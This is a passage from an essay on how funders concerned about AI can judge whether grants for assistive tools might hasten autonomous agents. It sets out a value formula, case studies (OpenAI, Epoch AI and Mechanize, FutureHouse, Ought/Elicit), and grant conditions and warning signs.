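Forethought thinks a grant could still be useful, because the market might take a year or two to adjust and the tool could be valuable in the meantime. A funder can choose applications with weak commercial demand, or work that is hard to automate because it needs people or slow biological experiments. It can also pay for a demonstration that persuades others to invest. But a demonstration could attract companies that want to replace the people the tool assists. For example, if a screening assistant proves how much researchers will pay for faster reviews, a company that wants to remove the researchers can use the same evidence.

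Forethought prefers speeding up good applications to slowing down dangerous ones for two reasons. Most people are happy to see a useful tool arrive sooner, whereas delaying a technology puts a funder in conflict with everyone who wants it. Acceleration is also easier, because one group can build a tool alone, but if one group declines to build something, others may build it instead. Forethought still supports some effort to slow down risky developments.

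Others can also step in when a maker withholds its records, since routine ones are usually easy to replace.

### What the Future of Life Foundation has paid for

The Future of Life Foundation, a nonprofit that supported Cotton-Barratt's work on the paper, put money into the idea a few months later. Its announcement, *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, offered researchers and builders a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000 to scope out and work on pilot projects for 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October 2025. The projects would be AI tools for coordination and for "epistemics", or helping people work out what is true. The job posting, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, also invited entrepreneurs to apply and promised a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area.

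The fellowship paid for people's time and early prototypes. A 12-week pilot has few users and hardly any records to protect, and demanding a veto share from someone on a $25,000 stipend would be excessive. But the foundation calls the programme an "incubator", so some pilots may grow into companies. An agent developer could then gain the skills and ideas behind them. The best time to agree on restraints is when a fellow asks for follow-on funding.

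### A simple model of the decision

A funder can put the benefit and the risk of backfire into one formula:

V = *B*(1 − *r*) − *A*(1 − *s*)*C*

Here *V* is the value of the grant, *B* is the tool's benefit, including any harm from agents that it prevents, and *r* is the chance that the tool would be built anyway. *A* is the number of days by which the product could speed up the arrival of agents, *s* is the chance that others would speed it up as much anyway, and *C* is the harm from agents arriving one day earlier.

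With the invented values *B* = 100, *r* = 0.5, *A* = 2 and *C* = 100, the tool's benefit is 50 after allowing for the chance that it would come anyway, and the harm from hastening agents is 200(1 − *s*). If restraints halve *A* to one day but make the tool 30% less useful, the benefit falls to 35 and the harm to 100(1 − *s*).

| Chance that others supply the push (*s*) | *V* without restraints | *V* with restraints |
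|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 25 |
| 0.85 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.65 | −20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −50 | −15 |

The restraints break even at *s* = 0.85, and above that their drawbacks outweigh their benefits. Between 0.75 and 0.85 they improve a grant that is worth making anyway, and between 0.65 and 0.75 they turn a harmful grant into a useful one. Below 0.65 the funder shouldn't pay for this product even with restraints.

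A funder who assumes that agents will arrive on the same date regardless should therefore worry less about backfire and also place less value on restraints. It's inconsistent to dismiss the danger of a grant because the big AI companies will build agents anyway, and then give up 30% of the product's usefulness to slow those agents down. The funder might still want a decision checkpoint because it makes the reviews better, but that benefit should be counted in *B*.

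The two chances are also likely to move together. If the market is moving so fast that someone else would supply the push towards agents, someone else may well supply the tool too. When *r* and *s* are equal, the formula becomes

V = (1 − *r*)(*B* − *AC*),

which is negative for these numbers whatever the value of *r*, because *B* is 100 and *AC* is 200. A high *s* rescues the grant only if *r* is lower. This supports Forethought's advice to look for applications that the market neglects.

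A funder who can't decide on a value of *s* can use an average, because *V* is linear in *s*. If 0.9 and 0.5 seem equally likely, the average is 0.7, at which the grant is worth −10 without restraints and 5 with them. So a funder who is quite unsure may have more reason to want restraints than one who is confident that agents are coming anyway.

This all depends on *A*, which nobody knows how to measure. With the other numbers unchanged, the restraints are worthwhile only if the product would bring agents forward by more than 0.3/(1 − *s*) days, which is 0.6 days at *s* = 0.5 and three days at *s* = 0.9. The screening assistant seems very unlikely to bring agents in general forward by three days, though it could have a much larger effect on agents that write systematic reviews. Its benefit to the world is also small, and the decision depends on how *A* compares with *B*/*C*, so a modest product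 with a modest effect on agents can give the same answer as a large product with a large effect.

It helps to estimate each route from tool to agent separately and add the results. Suppose the two days consist of half a day from routine clicks and verdicts, for which *s* is 0.95, and a day and a half from complete review histories, for which *s* is 0.5. The expected push is 0.5 × 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.775 days, which lowers *V* by 77.5, to −27.5. Almost all of that push comes from the histories. If moving them to the team's encrypted workspace eliminated that route and made the tool 10% less useful, *V* would rise to 45 − 2.5 = 42.5. Restraints on the routine records could then raise *V* by at most another 2.5.

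People also disagree about *C*. Someone who expects agents to do more good than harm would give it a negative value and so count backfire as a benefit. A funder should check that the people it pays don't think this way, or at least know if they do.

### Money and endorsement: the grant to OpenAI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab. The money would come in three yearly payments of $10 million (*OpenAI general support*, 2017). Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy and had argued for "tool mode" AI five years earlier, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. OpenAI wasn't selling an assistive tool, and Open Philanthropy knew that most of the lab's work was on advancing the state of the art. The grant is relevant here because a funder worried about AI paid an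 organisation that later became a leading seller of agents.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit of funding OpenAI to come from the partnership rather than the research the money would fund. It thought OpenAI was fairly likely to become extraordinarily important if transformative AI came soon, and it wanted a close relationship with such an organisation. It was also comfortable with the share of OpenAI's funding it would provide, because OpenAI had plenty of other income.

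The grant gave OpenAI money, and perhaps reputation, but there is no sign that it provided any staff, methods or data from a safer project. The main defence of the grant is therefore that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, an EA Forum discussion, one commenter reports going back through messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. The commenter puts the probability that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". More likely, it would have had to raise money sooner and would have created its for-profit company before 2019, or its first backers would have given more.

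This is a good answer to the claim that Open Philanthropy created OpenAI, which had launched in 2015, but it doesn't show that the grant had no effect on how fast OpenAI progressed. Another commenter compares research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. A lab with no other money could use a $30 million grant for 30 draws, which would give it a 26% chance of at least one success. If the lab could already afford 300 draws, the extra 30 would raise its chance from 95.1% to 96.4%. The first commenter thinks the analogy is bad, because labs raise money by telling a good story and reaching smaller milestones. Even if the analogy holds, a grant does little when the lab has much more money from other sources.

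Endorsement may have been harder to replace than the money. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that if the money wasn't important to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, namely acceptance as an AI safety project. He inferred these motives without direct evidence. But plenty of investors could have supplied $30 million, while very few funders were known for taking the dangers of AI seriously. In the model, *s* could be high for the money and much lower for the endorsement.

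Open Philanthropy was unusually open about its conflicts of interest. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisors and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a fuller one after three years. It would then ask whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing risk, "and/or" whether its own involvement was helping OpenAI become one. Those questions left so much room for judgement that a hopeful reviewer could answer yes to the second even if OpenAI was speeding up the development of dangerous systems, and the published plan included no event that would end the partnership.

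### Staff and know-how: Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, received about $13.3 million from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and March 2025, based on the amounts listed in its *Our funding*. In April 2025, several Epoch AI staff left to start Mechanize, a company that makes simulated workplaces for training agents. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) describe a plan to produce the environments, data and tests needed for "comprehensively automating work". They want to automate work as soon as possible, and they put the potential market at $60 trillion a year, the total earnings of the world's workers. Dyos (2025) reported in Fortune that the launch drew a lot of online criticism, in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*.

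Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) confirms that Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder and associate director, left for Mechanize with three other employees. Staff can also leave to work on AI safety, as another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, did when he started Apollo Research.

Some transfer of methods is very likely, because people remember what they have learned. All three signatories of the Mechanize announcement had just worked on GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation. Epoch AI's staff profile *Edu Roldán* dates GATE to 21 March 2025, less than four weeks before Mechanize launched. Working on the economics of automation and on benchmarks would be useful preparation for a company that sells training environments. But GATE was public, so rivals could read it too.

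There is no good evidence that data moved from Epoch AI to Mechanize. Epoch AI says it might negotiate a fair price when staff want to make money from work they did there, but it doesn't say that Mechanize bought anything. A fair price keeps donors from subsidizing a company, but it doesn't protect anyone from the agents. A maker trying not to help build such agents would have to refuse some sales at any price.

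Epoch's defence is that it never set out to slow AI. Its purpose is to improve public understanding, and it describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI is good and says it isn't a company incubator. It also did the work donors paid for. Epoch AI (2026) counts more than a hundred publications in 2025. Coefficient Giving evidently still found it worth funding, and gave it $8.5 million in April 2025 and about $26 million in 2026. If there was a mistake, it was assuming that a nonprofit popular with people worried about AI must employ people who shared the worry.

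OpenAI commissioned Epoch's benchmark FrontierMath, and in June 2025 was still the only AI company with access to the problems. Epoch admitted that it had told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked. It has promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access and disclose who funds them. Those promises make the results more trustworthy, but equal access could also help every agent developer.

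Funders concerned about AI often pay for such benchmarks. Open Philanthropy's *New York University LLM cybersecurity benchmark* describes a grant of $2,077,350 to measure how well agents carry out cyber operations. A benchmark like this can give early warning of a dangerous ability, but it can also give developers a target to train towards.

### Whole projects: FutureHouse and Ought

The science nonprofit FutureHouse launched in 2023, with backing from former Google head Eric Schmidt, to build an "AI scientist". Some of its early software answered questions from research papers, and by 2025 it offered agents that searched the literature and planned chemistry experiments. In November 2025 its founders launched a commercial spin-off, Edison Scientific, with an agent called Kosmos that can spend hours analysing data and reading papers.

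Both staff and methods moved from FutureHouse, a nonprofit, to a company. It is less clear whether users' records moved too, and a donor would have had to check the terms at the time. In defence of the move, a company can raise money for computing that donations might not cover. FutureHouse had also said from the beginning that it wanted to automate research, so donors who disliked agents had fair warning. For the same reason, the case is a poor example of a tool turning into an agent against its founders' wishes. It does show how work paid for by charity can give a company a head start.

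Ought is a closer match because it built Elicit, the nearest real counterpart to the screening assistant. Elicit finds and summarises research papers and now helps with systematic reviews, including the screening. Ought, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy helped to fund, studied how to break difficult reasoning into steps a person can check. In 2023 Elicit became a separate public-benefit company, and staff, methods and the product moved to it. When a product keeps its users, it normally keeps their accounts and history too.

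Ought argues that its approach should make AI easier to oversee, because developers build a system from steps that people understand instead of training it only on whether its final answer is right. Forethought likewise prefers agents assembled from visible steps, because they are more transparent than agents trained end to end. But the same steps could also serve as a plan for automating the whole review. It is hard to say whether Elicit has measurably sped up the development of agents, since several large AI companies were building their own research agents.

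None of the four cases clearly shows a restrained tool backfiring, because none of the recipients had adopted the kind of restraints described here. The cases do suggest that people and know-how move more readily than databases. Limits on records would not have stopped the Mechanize founders from leaving.

### Questions before the grant

The funder should first ask who would build the product without the grant, and when. The applicant can list every similar product and every investor it has approached. If an ordinary investor is ready to pay, *r* is probably high and the money could do more elsewhere. Even if *V* is positive, the grant has to be better than the funder's next-best use of the money.

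Then the funder can go through the routes to agents one at a time, asking what a developer could take and what it would use instead. For the screening assistant, the answers might look like this:

| Route | What an agent developer could gain | Could others supply it? | What to ask the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Review histories and expert corrections | Only partly | Who can read them, and for how long? |
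| Methods | Ways to collect feedback and split a review into steps | Mostly | What will you publish, license or sell? |
| Connections | Access to research databases and reference libraries | Yes | Which permissions does each feature need? |
| Staff | People who understand both reviews and AI | Mostly | What would you like to build in five years? |
| Money | Revenue or investment for an agent project | Yes | Does any owner or sister company build agents? |
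| Endorsement | Trust among cautious buyers and researchers | Hardly | How will you describe our support? |

The question about the next five years is worth asking senior staff as well as founders. People can hold any view of AI they like, and their plans may change, but a funder who never asks cannot reasonably be surprised by what they do later. A written record of the answers also helps, because people tend to remember what they said in ways that favour them.

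Donors don't always ask whether a project could backfire. In early 2025 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who made grants through the funding platform Manifund, gave Epoch $200,000 to pilot a new benchmark. Manifund lists his two main reservations as that the pilot might not work and that Epoch already had other funding. The write-up was shorter than Manifund would have preferred, because Epoch didn't want rivals to copy the idea, but the platform approved the grant anyway. Manifund's *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI* records that the platform also deferred considerably to the person recommending the grant. This is reasonable for a small pilot, and nothing connects the grant to Mechanize, but it would have taken little effort to add a one-line question about who else would use the benchmark.

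A funder should also ask someone with no ties to the applicant to estimate *r*, *s* and *A* independently. Disclosing a conflict of interest, as Open Philanthropy did, lets outsiders give the decision less weight, but it doesn't improve the estimate. If the two estimates of *s* are 0.9 and 0.5, the funder at least knows to investigate *s*.

### Conditions to attach

Suppose the funder decides to support the screening assistant with $600,000 over two years. It could pay $150,000 every six months, provided an outside engineer confirms that the product still matches an agreed list of records, permissions and checkpoints. Smaller payments give the funder more influence but make hiring harder, so the list should contain only things that affect *V*.

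The grant should pay for a specific product, since general support can be spent on an agent. The maker should have to report any plan to build an agent, take money from an agent developer or discuss a sale. If it changes its purpose, it should return any unspent money. This matters most for long grants, because an organisation can honestly change its mind with a year of funding left. The rules for a sale belong in the charter and customer contracts.

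The funding terms need a separate condition for methods, because a maker might want to publish its dataset of corrections or its benchmark, as a good research group normally would. The funder and the maker can agree on a rule beforehand, such as publishing whatever helps other teams check the assistant's accuracy but withholding the cases most useful for training. The drawback is that other researchers can't fully check results from data they can't see.

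Staff are much harder to bind. California won't enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, and a funder who demanded one elsewhere would put off good applicants. The maker can reasonably stop departing staff from taking data or unpublished code, but not from using what they know, so the funder should include that risk in *A* from the start.

Some grants could pay for the restraints alone. The screening assistant's restraints cost its maker about $150,000 a year. If the maker would otherwise run an unrestrained version, a grant for that amount secures the reduction in *A* but makes the product less useful. With the model's invented numbers, the grant is worth 35 at *s* = 0.5 and −5 at *s* = 0.9, before subtracting its cost. The maker has an incentive to threaten to drop restraints it would have kept without a grant, so the funder should ask what the product records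 and permits today.

### Warning signs and when to stop

A funder can watch for changes that tend to come before a product turns into an agent. Most of these changes have innocent explanations, so the funder should usually start by asking why they were made.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What the funder should do |
|---|---|---|
| The product asks for a permission that no current feature needs | A feature is nearly ready | Ask which one, and set a date for removing the permission |
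| Researchers catch fewer planted errors | The planted errors have become harder | Have the team check them, then pause new features |
| A release adds "approve all" or fills in verdicts | Customers asked for it | Hold the next payment until the maker removes it |
| Job adverts ask for experience in training agents | The maker needs people who understand rivals | Ask for a list of current projects |
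| An agent developer becomes a major customer or investor | It has a research team that writes reviews | Check what data and code it receives |
| Three rivals offer the same restrained product | The idea has succeeded | Raise *r* and consider ending the grant |

Before making the first payment, the funder should write down what would make it stop funding, because it will later have friends at the organisation and a reputation tied to the grant, which could make it reluctant to stop. It should end the funding immediately if the maker gives researchers' records to an agent developer, or if the maker removes the checkpoint and refuses to restore it. Otherwise, the funder can estimate *V* again every six months, counting only future costs and benefits and ignoring money already spent and harm already done.

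Ending a grant can itself do harm. If the grant covers a quarter of the maker's budget and ends without notice, the maker may accept money from the first investor who offers it, and that investor may want the maker to build an agent. The funder could set aside a final payment of, say, $50,000 to help teams export their reviews, delete the maker's remaining records and pay an auditor to check the deletion. It should release the payment only after the auditor reports.
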